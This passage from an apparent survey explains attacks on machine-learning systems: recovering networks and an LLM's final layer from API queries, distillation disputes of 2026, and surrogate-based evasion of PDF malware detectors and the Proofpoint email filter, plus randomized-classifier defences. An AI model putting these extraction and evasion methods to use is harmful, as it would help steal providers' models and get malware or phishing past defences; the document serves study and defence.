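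Suppose the service in the example reports only whether $f(x)$ is positive. Near $(4/3, 2/3)$, the boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ where the first unit is off and the line $5x_1 - 4x_2 = 4$ where it is on. The lines meet at that point, where the unit's total is zero. The gradient of $f$ is $(-1, -1)$ where the unit is off and $(5, -4)$ where it is on. Their difference, $(6, -3)$, is 3 times the unit's weights.

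The attacker can't do this subtraction directly, because they can learn the direction of each gradient from labels but not its length. They know only that the unit's weights lie in the plane that contains both directions. This doesn't narrow down the weights if the network has just two inputs, since the plane is then the whole input space. With many inputs, a second bend caused by the same unit gives another plane, and normally only one direction lies in both planes, which gives the weights up to scale and sign.

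Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to recover equivalent ReLU networks from labels alone. Their networks had up to 100,000 parameters, and each extraction took at most several hours on one processor core. But a large parameter count can come from a large input, since a single unit that takes a CIFAR-10 image as input has 3,072 weights. The difficulty comes from the number of units, because the method takes exponential time, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) points out.

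Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, reduced the computing time for hard-label extraction from exponential to polynomial. They applied their method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers and nearly a million parameters. Hiding the scores therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's weights stay secret, although Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had suggested it as a defence five years earlier.

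Ito and colleagues dispute that the label-only attack always takes polynomial time. They show that even one unit that is always or almost always on can stop the attack, and that ignoring it causes a significant error. The attacker is unlikely to find a bend caused by such a unit. The attacker could look for a rare input that switches the unit off, but this gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Canales-Martínez and colleagues never found an always-on unit in their trained networks, but a unit that switches off very rarely can cause the same problem.

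The attacker also has to work out which bends come from the same unit, and this sorting took much of the computing time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaced it with tests that need less computation and reports that extraction became several orders of magnitude faster. The experiments included a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. The method therefore now covers some networks that aren't fully connected, but these networks are still tiny by modern standards.

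All of these attacks need very precise measurements. *Beyond Scalar Probes* notes that recovering the signs depends on highly accurate weights, so rounding inside the target can seriously limit the attack. As with kernel SVMs, a service that accepts only ordinary digital images would block the tiny input changes that the measurements require.

### The final layer of a language model

For large language models, researchers have recovered one layer exactly, up to a change of coordinates. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the hidden layers produce a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state, and the final layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden width $h$ is typically in the thousands, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

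This difference in size is what the attack exploits. Suppose a model had only three tokens and a hidden width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third score is then always the sum of the first two, so the three scores define a point on the same plane whatever the prompt. For the same reason, a real model's scores for tens of thousands of tokens lie in a subspace of dimension $h$.

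The attacker sends more than $h$ different prompts and makes the returned scores the columns of a matrix $Q$. If the columns of $H$ are the hidden states, then

$$Q = WH = (WM)(M^{-1}H)$$

for any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $M$. Singular value decomposition, which Ali and colleagues used to count support vectors, shows how many dimensions the columns of $Q$ span. The singular values drop sharply after the $h$th, which reveals the hidden width. The decomposition also gives the final layer as $WM$, with $M$ unknown. No set of scores can determine $M$, because a model could apply $M^{-1}$ to its hidden state and $WM$ in its final layer and give exactly the same answers.

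*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used this method on commercial services. It recovered the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. It estimated that recovering the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The services returned scores for only a few top tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token's score. A large enough bias pushed a token into the returned list, and the attacker could then subtract the bias. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

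With more queries, the attacker can narrow down $M$. Many models rescale the hidden state just before the final layer so that it lies on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid reveals everything about $M$ except a rotation or reflection. The fit takes

$$\binom{h+1}{2} + (h+1)$$

lists of scores. For a width of 1,024 this is 525,825, about 500 times as many as the basic attack needs.

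*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis one layer further back. If an earlier layer compresses the information into fewer dimensions and then transforms it nonlinearly, the scores can span many dimensions while varying in only a few, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper spans two dimensions but has only one. Measuring this smaller number reveals the narrow layer but not its weights, and the final layer alone isn't enough to run the model.

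### Distillation

An attacker can build a model with similar abilities without obtaining the original's weights. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains a new model on them. The new model learns its own parameters and can differ in size and design. The retraining attacks of Tramèr and colleagues use the same idea, but a language model's answers are whole texts, which can contain worked solutions and code as well as a classification.

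*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines the two approaches and shows how different their results can be. It first tried to recover parameters, and had access to the target's gradients, internal values and parameters, which a customer wouldn't have. In the deepest hidden layer of its largest artificial test network, it recovered between 51 and 57 units when the network used leaky ReLUs, which let a little of the signal through when they are off, and none when it used ordinary ReLUs. It then trained copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers on their labels, and these agreed with the originals on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs, far above the 10% expected from random guesses. Even perfect agreement on a test set wouldn't identify the parameters, since very different networks can give the same answers on it.

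### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using distillation to copy abilities of its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic used request metadata and other technical traces to attribute over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

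Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary heavy users. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

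In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned about distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that these companies extracted billions of tokens from US models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its use at this scale in breach of the US companies' terms, through proxies and shared subscriptions that hide who is sending the queries. They did not allege that any of the Chinese companies recovered a model's parameters by querying it.

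The warning lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 wasn't public until August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't public until September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the details, though it doesn't show that the accusation as a whole is false.

Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. China's foreign ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations". Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too.

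In July, a White House official had already accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) quoted the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot used those answers in the last stage of training, or used older Claude models, as the agencies also allege. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about K3.

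The difference between copying a model's behaviour and obtaining its parameters also affects how US export controls apply. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told Fortune in June that querying a model through an interface "is not exporting the model". One bill then in committee, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the controls to foreign customers who use American technology remotely.

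## Malicious PDFs and an email filter: using a copy to evade the original

A rough copy of a detector can be enough for an attacker to get a malicious file past the original. The attacker can query the copy any number of times without the defender seeing. They can also calculate the copy's gradient, which shows how to change the file so that its score falls fastest. A service that returns only labels doesn't reveal its gradient. However, a file altered to fool the copy may not fool the original.

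Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this approach on detectors of PDF malware in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Earlier work on evasion, such as Lowd and Meek's, covered only linear classifiers and those with a convex region on one side of the boundary. The new method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including most kernel SVMs.

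### Lowering the score of a malicious PDF

A PDF consists of objects such as pages, images and scripts, and keywords identify each object's type. The detectors in the study counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. An attacker can easily add objects, because the format allows anyone to append a new version to an existing file, but can't easily remove them without corrupting the file. The attacker can therefore raise the keyword counts but can't easily lower them.

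Let $x^0$ be the original malicious file and $\hat g(x)$ the copy's score, which is positive for malicious files. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_x \ \hat g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max}, \quad x \geq x^0$$

where $d$ is the total difference in keyword counts, here simply the number of keywords added. Lowd and Meek's spammer looked for the smallest change that would get a message accepted. Here the attacker fixes the largest change they can tolerate and pushes the score as low as possible. Biggio and colleagues' reason is that a defender could catch a file that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. A low score also leaves room for error if the copy's boundary is a little off.

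For a linear SVM, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the attacker keeps adding the most helpful keyword until it reaches the maximum count (100 in the study), and then moves on to the next best. For a kernel SVM, the gradient depends on the file. With the Gaussian kernel, the gradient that Ali and colleagues used to find the support vectors' subspace can be rearranged as

$$\nabla g(x) = 2\gamma \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, x)\,(x_i - x)$$

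To lower the score, the attacker moves against this gradient, away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. The nearest support vectors have by far the most influence.

This can leave the attacker stuck. Suppose there are two keywords, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, with a malicious support vector at $(0, 0)$ with coefficient $1$ and a legitimate one at $(0, 10)$ with coefficient $-1$. The attacker's file is $(1, 0)$, with a score of about 1.1. The malicious support vector is so much closer that the gradient for the first keyword is over 2,000 times that for the second, so the attacker keeps adding the first keyword. At $(10, 0)$ the file is far from both support vectors, both kernel values are almost zero, and the score has levelled off at $b = 0.2$. The detector still blocks the file, and the gradient is now almost zero, so it no longer guides the attacker past the detector.

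Biggio and colleagues' solution is to reward the attacker for resembling known legitimate files:

$$\min_x \ \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i\ \text{legitimate}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x, x_i)}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over $n$ legitimate files the attacker has collected. Each file adds a bonus that grows as the altered file gets closer to it. The constant $h$ controls how far away a legitimate file can be and still have an effect, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term.

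In the example, suppose the file at $(0, 10)$ is the only legitimate one, with $h = 10$ and $\lambda = 10$. Adding the first keyword once would lower the score by 0.23 but reduce the bonus by 0.32, so the attacker no longer gains from it. Adding the second keyword once raises the bonus by 0.35. After ten such additions, the file is at $(1, 10)$ with a score of about $-0.7$, and the detector accepts it.

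When an attack could succeed by following the score alone, the extra term may make it need more changes, because it must also imitate legitimate files. Biggio and colleagues illustrated this with a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the extra term, the attack quickly produced an image that the SVM classified as a 7, although it hardly looked like one. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the image came to look like a mixture of the two digits.

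### Results with the real detector and with a copy

The PDF experiments used 500 malicious files from a public malware collection and 500 legitimate files from the web. Biggio and colleagues randomly split these files into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and repeated this five times. They attacked linear SVMs, Gaussian SVMs and small neural networks with one hidden layer, and set each detector's threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of legitimate files.

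In one scenario, the attacker knew the detector completely. In the other, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but not its parameters or training data. This second attacker collected 100 files, had the detector label them, and trained a surrogate of the same type on the labeled files.

With full knowledge, the attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The penalty on margin violations, $C$, made no difference. The attacker usually added "/Linearized" first, a keyword that appears mainly in legitimate files. The Gaussian SVMs were harder to evade but still vulnerable. With only the surrogate, the attacker's success rate was "only slightly lower" for all three types of classifier. Biggio and colleagues plot the rates as curves for up to 50 added keywords.

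The neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the SVMs, mostly because of a weakness in the attack. The network's output passes through a sigmoid, so its gradient contains the factor $g(1-g)$, where $g$ is the network's probability that the file is malicious. When $g$ is 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, and a small change to the file has almost no effect on the score. The attack therefore stopped almost immediately on many malicious files. Adding the term for resembling legitimate files gave the attack a direction to follow, and its success rate rose considerably, both with the surrogate and with full knowledge.

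The same term also helped against the Gaussian SVM when the attacker had full knowledge. But Biggio and colleagues report in their 2014 chapter on SVMs that it brought no significant improvement when the attacker had only a surrogate. Against the linear SVM, the term made the attack worse in both scenarios, as expected when the attack already works without it.

The attack lost little by using a surrogate, even though the surrogate was trained on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target. But those files came from the same collection as the target's, and a real attacker's sample might be less similar. The two classes were also easy to separate. The targets classified almost all the test files correctly, and surrogates trained on the true labels did about as well as those trained on the target's answers, so an attacker with 100 correctly labelled files could have skipped the queries. Queries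 matter more when the target makes many mistakes or the attacker doesn't have labelled data.

Biggio and colleagues say it is straightforward to turn the altered counts back into a real PDF, for example by inserting comments or pages. Doing this would be harder if the detector counted short overlapping sequences of bytes, because one edit would then change several counts at once.

They also suggest defending the filter by drawing the boundary tightly around the legitimate files, so that a malicious file has to resemble them closely to pass. A file that contains a working exploit may not be able to. But a tighter boundary would probably block more unusual legitimate files.

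### Why changes that fool a copy often fool the target

Researchers call this effect transfer. A linear classifier shows why the copy doesn't have to be good. Suppose an attacker can shift every pixel of an image by up to $\varepsilon$ and wants to lower the score. With the copy's weights $\hat w$, the best they can do is to shift each pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The target, whose weights are $w$, then changes its score by

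$$-\varepsilon \sum_i w_i\, \text{sign}(\hat w_i)$$

Each pixel for which the copy has the right sign lowers the target's score by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and each pixel with the wrong sign raises it by that amount. The sizes of the copy's weights don't matter. If the signs are right for pixels that carry 80% of the target's total weight, the attacker gets $0.8 - 0.2 = 60\%$ of the reduction they would get with perfect knowledge. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so 60% may be enough to evade the target.

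In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested whether attacks built on a surrogate transfer to models hosted by three companies, using only the labels those models returned. Their attack changes pixels in the same way, taking the sign of each change from the gradient of the surrogate's error. They found that the gradients of the surrogate and target were correlated, which fits the explanation above.

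Papernot and colleagues started with about 100 images, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the results. They then made a new version of each image by shifting every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that most affected the surrogate's output for that image's label. They had the target label the new images and repeated the process. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. They had also tried querying the target with random noise, but surrogates trained on it failed to learn.

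Papernot and colleagues first attacked a neural network for handwritten digits, which the company MetaMind had trained for them on 50,000 images. MetaMind told them the network's accuracy (about 95%) but nothing about its design. One surrogate started from 150 images in a standard test set and was only 81% accurate, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the images altered to fool that surrogate. Another started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67% accurate, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the images altered to fool it. The alterations were large, changing pixel brightness by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), though Papernot and colleagues say that people could still recognise the digits.

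They repeated the attack on digit classifiers trained by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the surrogate. The table shows the share of altered images that each target misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
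| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refined method saves queries by extending only a random part of the collection in later rounds, and it periodically reverses the direction of the shifts. The targets misclassified about 8% of unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of these errors. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which may be why the logistic surrogate did so well with 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues never found out what method Google used.

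The copies had fairly low fidelity. In separate tests on models that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the best surrogates agreed with an SVM on about 84% of test images and with a neural network on 89%. Tramèr and colleagues aimed for over 99% agreement, but an attacker who only wants to cause errors doesn't need that much. More accurate surrogates didn't reliably work better, either. In a test on traffic signs, images made with a 60% accurate surrogate fooled the target at least about as often as images made with 71% accurate surrogates.

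Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, argue that even a linear approximation of a curved boundary is enough, because an attacker can make up for a lower success rate by sending more attacks. Their simulated attackers knew only the number, range and type of the features, and saw only whether the classifier accepted an input. On average across ten data sets, more than 95% of their attacks got through. Their task was easier than the PDF attacker's, because any input the classifier accepted counted as a success, even if it wasn't close to a particular malicious original. A spammer might have that much freedom, but someone altering a malicious PDF has to keep the malware working.

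### Defences that only hide the gradient

Transfer also defeats some defences that look effective against an attacker with full knowledge. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on both ordinary images and images altered by up to 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of 0.4. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time when they calculated the changes from the classifier's own gradient, and 71% of the time when they used a surrogate's gradient.

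Attackers who knew less about the classifier did better because this kind of training flattens the classifier's score around the training images without moving the boundary far enough away. The classifier's own gradient is therefore a poor guide, as it was for the neural networks in the PDF study. A surrogate trained in the ordinary way lacks this flatness, so its gradient still points towards the boundary. Papernot and colleagues call such defences gradient masking.

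Training on larger changes did work. After training with changes of 0.3, the classifier misclassified only 1.3% of images altered by 0.3 using a surrogate, and 10% of those altered by 0.4. A defender who tests a classifier only against attacks that use its own gradient could easily conclude that training on smaller changes had worked too.

### Causing a particular error

In all these image tests, any wrong label counted as a success. An attacker may want a specific label, for example to make a face recognition system identify them as a particular employee. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, compared the two goals on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They built the surrogate from queries, as Papernot and colleagues had done. Over 80% of the altered images that fooled the surrogate also made the target give a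 wrong label, but only 56% of those aimed at a chosen label made it give that label.

Causing a chosen error is harder than causing any error, because the copy has to be accurate about where one particular class lies, while any of the 99 wrong classes counts as an error. It is no harder for a spam filter or malware detector with two classes, because the only way to misclassify a malicious input is to label it "legitimate", which is what the attacker wants.

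Papernot and colleagues attacked models at Amazon, Google and MetaMind that they had created in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that this differs from attacking a service such as Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data. There is some evidence that transfer works on such services too. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes cases from a catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes how a group at UC Berkeley copied machine translation systems. Inputs designed on the copy caused the public websites of Google Translate and Systran to change chosen words and drop sentences.

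### The Proofpoint email filter

In September 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented a copy of part of a commercial email filter, Proofpoint Email Protection. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe their code as a tool for collecting the filter's scores and building a "copy-cat model for abuse". The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities later listed the case as CVE-2019-20634.

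The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), outsiders could see the scores if they emailed a nonexistent address and the customer's own mail server sent back a bounce message that included them.

According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the researchers trained a neural network to predict one of these scores from the words in an email. They examined the copy to find which words raised or lowered the score, and used the results to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter. This resembles Lowd and Meek's good word attack, except that the researchers learned more from each email they scored and searched for words on their own computer.

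The sources disagree about how much this achieved. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) says that an attacker could craft emails that receive preferable scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", but doesn't say that any arrived. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says that the emails went undetected. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that this part of the filter didn't look for viruses or malware. It added that most customers also used a newer scoring system that updates in real time and separately for each recipient, and that the same method therefore wouldn't work on it.

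The case is good evidence that outsiders could copy a commercial filter's scoring and improve their emails' scores, but weak evidence about how many malicious emails got through, because neither NIST nor Proofpoint gives figures. Proofpoint's point about the newer system is strong if most customers did use it. Its other arguments are less convincing. An interim score can still help an attacker if it correlates with the final decision, and a phishing email can do harm without containing malware. Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, but a copy would stay useful if the effects of common words changed much more slowly.

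Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and its response doesn't mention a patch. It recommended that customers configure the product to reject mail for nonexistent recipients, which prevents the revealing bounce messages. Customers could also stop adding the scores to headers, which Proofpoint said would not affect how well the filter worked. These measures hide the scores but not the labels.

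Proofpoint also stressed that it combines several detection methods, so fooling one isn't enough. Another case on PromptRiskDB supports this. Attackers tried to evade a phishing website detector, but other components of the same system identified the sites.

Attackers can also get around a filter without a copy of it. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that inserted invisible characters into words such as "funding". A person reads the word normally, but a filter may not recognise it. This disrupts the step that turns text into features, so the attacker doesn't need to know what weight the filter gives the word.

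## Choosing at random between two classifiers

Nearly all the attacks so far were on classifiers that give the same input the same answer every time. A defender can instead train two classifiers and pick one at random for each input. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out how much this hampers reverse engineering and when it is worth the loss in accuracy. They first considered a single fixed classifier and concluded that if a defender can learn it efficiently, an attacker can copy it efficiently.

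### Copying whatever the defender can learn

Let $H$ be a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given list of features, and let $e_H$ be the error rate of its best member. This rate may be above zero, because the true labels may not follow any member of $H$ exactly. Vorobeychik and Li call $H$ efficiently learnable if some algorithm very probably finds a member with an error rate of at most $e_H + \varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of the data. The number of examples and the computing time it needs must grow at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.

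The proof that an attacker can copy such a classifier is short.

1. The defender trains on real data and deploys some classifier $\hat h$ from $H$.
2. The attacker collects inputs from the same distribution and records the answer $\hat h$ gives to each.
3. These answers are the labels of a new learning problem, in which $\hat h$ is right by definition.
4. Since $\hat h$ belongs to $H$ and makes no errors on this problem, the lowest possible error rate in $H$ is now zero.
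5. The defender's algorithm works for any data, so the attacker can run it on these examples and get a copy that disagrees with $\hat h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

The attacker's problem is usually easier than the defender's, because the defender's labels contain errors that no member of $H$ can fit. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed in the worst case is roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$ with such errors and $d/\varepsilon$ without them, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class. For a linear classifier with 100 features and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this means about a million examples for the defender and 10,000 for the attacker, ignoring constants and logarithms.

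Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover linear classifiers, because they aren't efficiently learnable under this definition. If labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways, finding a nearly optimal linear classifier is NP-hard in the worst case. But the attacker only needs an algorithm that works on error-free labels. Each answer then gives an inequality in the weights, either $w \cdot x + b > 0$ or the reverse, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy all of them. So the attacker can succeed even when the defender has no guarantee of finding a good classifier.

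The other premises matter more in practice. An attacker who trains a model of the wrong type may not be able to get the error close to zero. The attacker also needs representative inputs, but a spammer, for example, can't read other people's legitimate mail. A spammer can use public email collections instead, but the guarantee then covers only inputs like those in the collections.

The theorem is also about average agreement, whereas an evader needs a low-cost input that the classifier accepts. For example, Lowd and Meek's kind of attacker can't efficiently evade the filter that accepts exactly two combinations of $n$ words. A copy that accepts only the combination the attacker already has is wrong on just one of the $2^n$ possible combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, this copy is almost perfect, but it doesn't help the attacker find the other accepted combination. Vorobeychik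 and Li nonetheless present the theorem as a significant generalisation of the earlier results on ACRE, the problem of finding a low-cost accepted input.

Vorobeychik and Li tested the theorem on the Enron emails, a widely used public collection. They trained a filter, had it label a sample of emails, and gave the labeled emails to an attacker who used the same learning algorithm. The results broadly matched the theory for naive Bayes and matched it much more closely for SVMs. They attribute the difference largely to the SVM being the more effective algorithm. They show the error rates only as graphs. The attacker had both representative inputs and the right model class, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do without them.

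### What a coin toss hides

Suppose the defender makes a new random choice for each input, using classifier $h_1$ with probability $p$ and $h_2$ otherwise. The attacker still wants a single fixed copy. Let $\Delta$ be the share of inputs on which $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree.

On the other inputs the answer never varies, so the copy can match it. When the two disagree, the answer is that of $h_1$ with probability $p$ and that of $h_2$ with probability $1-p$. Whatever fixed answer the copy gives, it is wrong with a probability of at least the smaller of these. The best the attacker can do is to copy the classifier that the defender uses more often, and the error is then

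$$\Delta \cdot \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

With more than two classifiers, an attacker who copies classifier $i$ has an error of $\sum_{j \neq i} p_j \Delta_{ij}$, where $p_j$ is the probability of using classifier $j$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which $i$ and $j$ disagree. The attacker picks the $i$ that minimizes this error. Vorobeychik and Li note that the result is only an upper bound on the lowest error the attacker can achieve, since some other function may fit the answers better than any single classifier does. A majority vote of the classifiers might do so.

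Accurate classifiers can't disagree often. With two classes, exactly one classifier is wrong whenever two of them disagree, so $\Delta_{ij}$ is at most the sum of their error rates. If the worst classifier in the pool has error rate $\bar\varepsilon$, the attacker's error is at most $2\bar\varepsilon$.

Suppose both classifiers have an error rate of 5% and they disagree on 8% of inputs. Then both are wrong on 1% of inputs, and each alone is wrong on another 4%. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the attacker's best copy gives a different answer from the defender 4% of the time. The general bound allows up to 10%.

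This 4% only reflects the unpredictability of a coin toss, not information that the defender has kept secret. An attacker who can repeat a query can find out which inputs the classifiers disagree on. If exactly one of them accepts a message, the probability of ten acceptances in a row is $1/1024$. So an attacker who sees ten acceptances can be fairly confident that both classifiers accept the message and that it will get through every time.

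In a second Enron experiment, Vorobeychik and Li split the features into two halves, trained a classifier on each half, and chose between them with equal probability. This substantially reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy when the defender had few training emails. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, because both classifiers became more accurate, which made them more alike and reduced $\Delta$.

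### Even mixing or none

How often should the defender use each classifier if one is more accurate? Let $h_2$ be the better one, with error rates $\varepsilon_2 \leq \varepsilon_1$. Vorobeychik and Li first consider a defender who puts a weight of $\beta$ on the attacker's copying error and $1-\beta$ on their own classification error, and so maximises

$$\beta\, \Delta \min(p, 1-p) - (1-\beta)\big(p\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-p)\,\varepsilon_2\big)$$

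As $p$ rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$, this changes at the constant rate $\beta\Delta - (1-\beta)(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$. The best choice is $p = \tfrac12$ if the rate is positive and $p = 0$ if it is negative. Raising $p$ above $\tfrac12$ never helps, because it makes copying easier without making the defender more accurate. With error rates of 7% and 5% and a disagreement of 8%, the defender should mix evenly if $\beta$ is above 0.2 and otherwise use only the better classifier. Vorobeychik and Li found this abrupt switch surprising, because in other security problems, such as planning random airport patrols, the best probabilities usually shift gradually towards the better option.

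But a copying error does the defender no good unless it makes attacks fail, so they went on to model the attacks themselves. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one classifier and finds a single malicious input that it accepts. The attack always works if the defender happens to use that classifier. If the defender uses the other one, Vorobeychik and Li assume that the attack works with probability $1-\Delta$, because that is how often the two classifiers agree. An attack on $h_1$ then succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)(1-\Delta)$, and an attack on $h_2$ with probability $(1-p) + p(1-\Delta)$. The attacker chooses the larger, so the defender does best by making them equal with $p = \tfrac12$. The success rate is then

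$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

In the example with 8% disagreement this is 96%, hardly better than the 100% for a single classifier.

The formula implies that more accurate classifiers tend to do worse after an attack. Two classifiers with error rates of 1% can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, so a targeted attack succeeds at least 99% of the time. With error rates of 20%, they can disagree on up to 40% of inputs, which could lower the attack's success rate to 80%. Vorobeychik and Li see a trade-off between accuracy on current data and resistance to later attacks, though they don't recommend using bad classifiers.

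This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about $1-\Delta$, which is measured over all inputs, including the many easy ones that both classifiers get right. An input that evades $h_1$ is one that $h_1$ gets wrong. In the example, $h_1$ is wrong on 5% of inputs and both are wrong on 1%, so $h_2$ shares only a fifth of the errors of $h_1$. If the same holds for malicious inputs, an attacker who sends a random malicious input that $h_1$ naturally misses gets through 60% of the time, not 96%. Inputs designed to fool a classifier often transfer much better than its natural errors, as the attacks with surrogates showed, so the true figure could be higher, but a defender can't calculate it from $\Delta$.

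Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a condition that avoids this problem. Their attacker may change each input within a fixed limit and chooses the change most likely to cause an error, given the probabilities of the two classifiers. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can fool each classifier on its own. Let $R$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but not both with the same change. Mixing the two is better than using the stronger one alone exactly when

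$$R > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

In that case even mixing is best, and the attacker succeeds on a fraction $\tfrac12(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - R)$ of inputs. If $\eta_1$ is 50%, $\eta_2$ is 45% and $R$ is 10%, even mixing reduces the success rate from 45% to 42.5%. The theorem holds for any two classifiers, including deep neural networks, and confirms that the best choice is either to mix evenly or not to mix at all.

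$R$ can't be larger than the smaller of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, so mixing can at most halve the attacker's success rate. Dbouk and Shanbhag say a large $R$ is very difficult to achieve in practice, because changes that fool one classifier tend to fool the other.

According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Pinot and colleagues used game theory in 2020 to show that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. They also built a defence based on this idea, but two groups later broke it with stronger attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that an attacker could always fool the second of the defence's two classifiers, but not always the first. So $\eta_2 = 100\%$, and randomising helps only if $R$ is greater than $1 - \eta_1$, which is impossible if the attacker can fool the first classifier on half of the inputs or fewer.

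### Attacks on many inputs at once

Many attackers don't need one particular message to get through. Vorobeychik and Li call an attack indiscriminate if it affects a broad range of inputs, as a new template for bulk spam might. In their simplest model, the attack causes errors on a share $f$ of inputs, whichever classifier answers. The defender's total error is then

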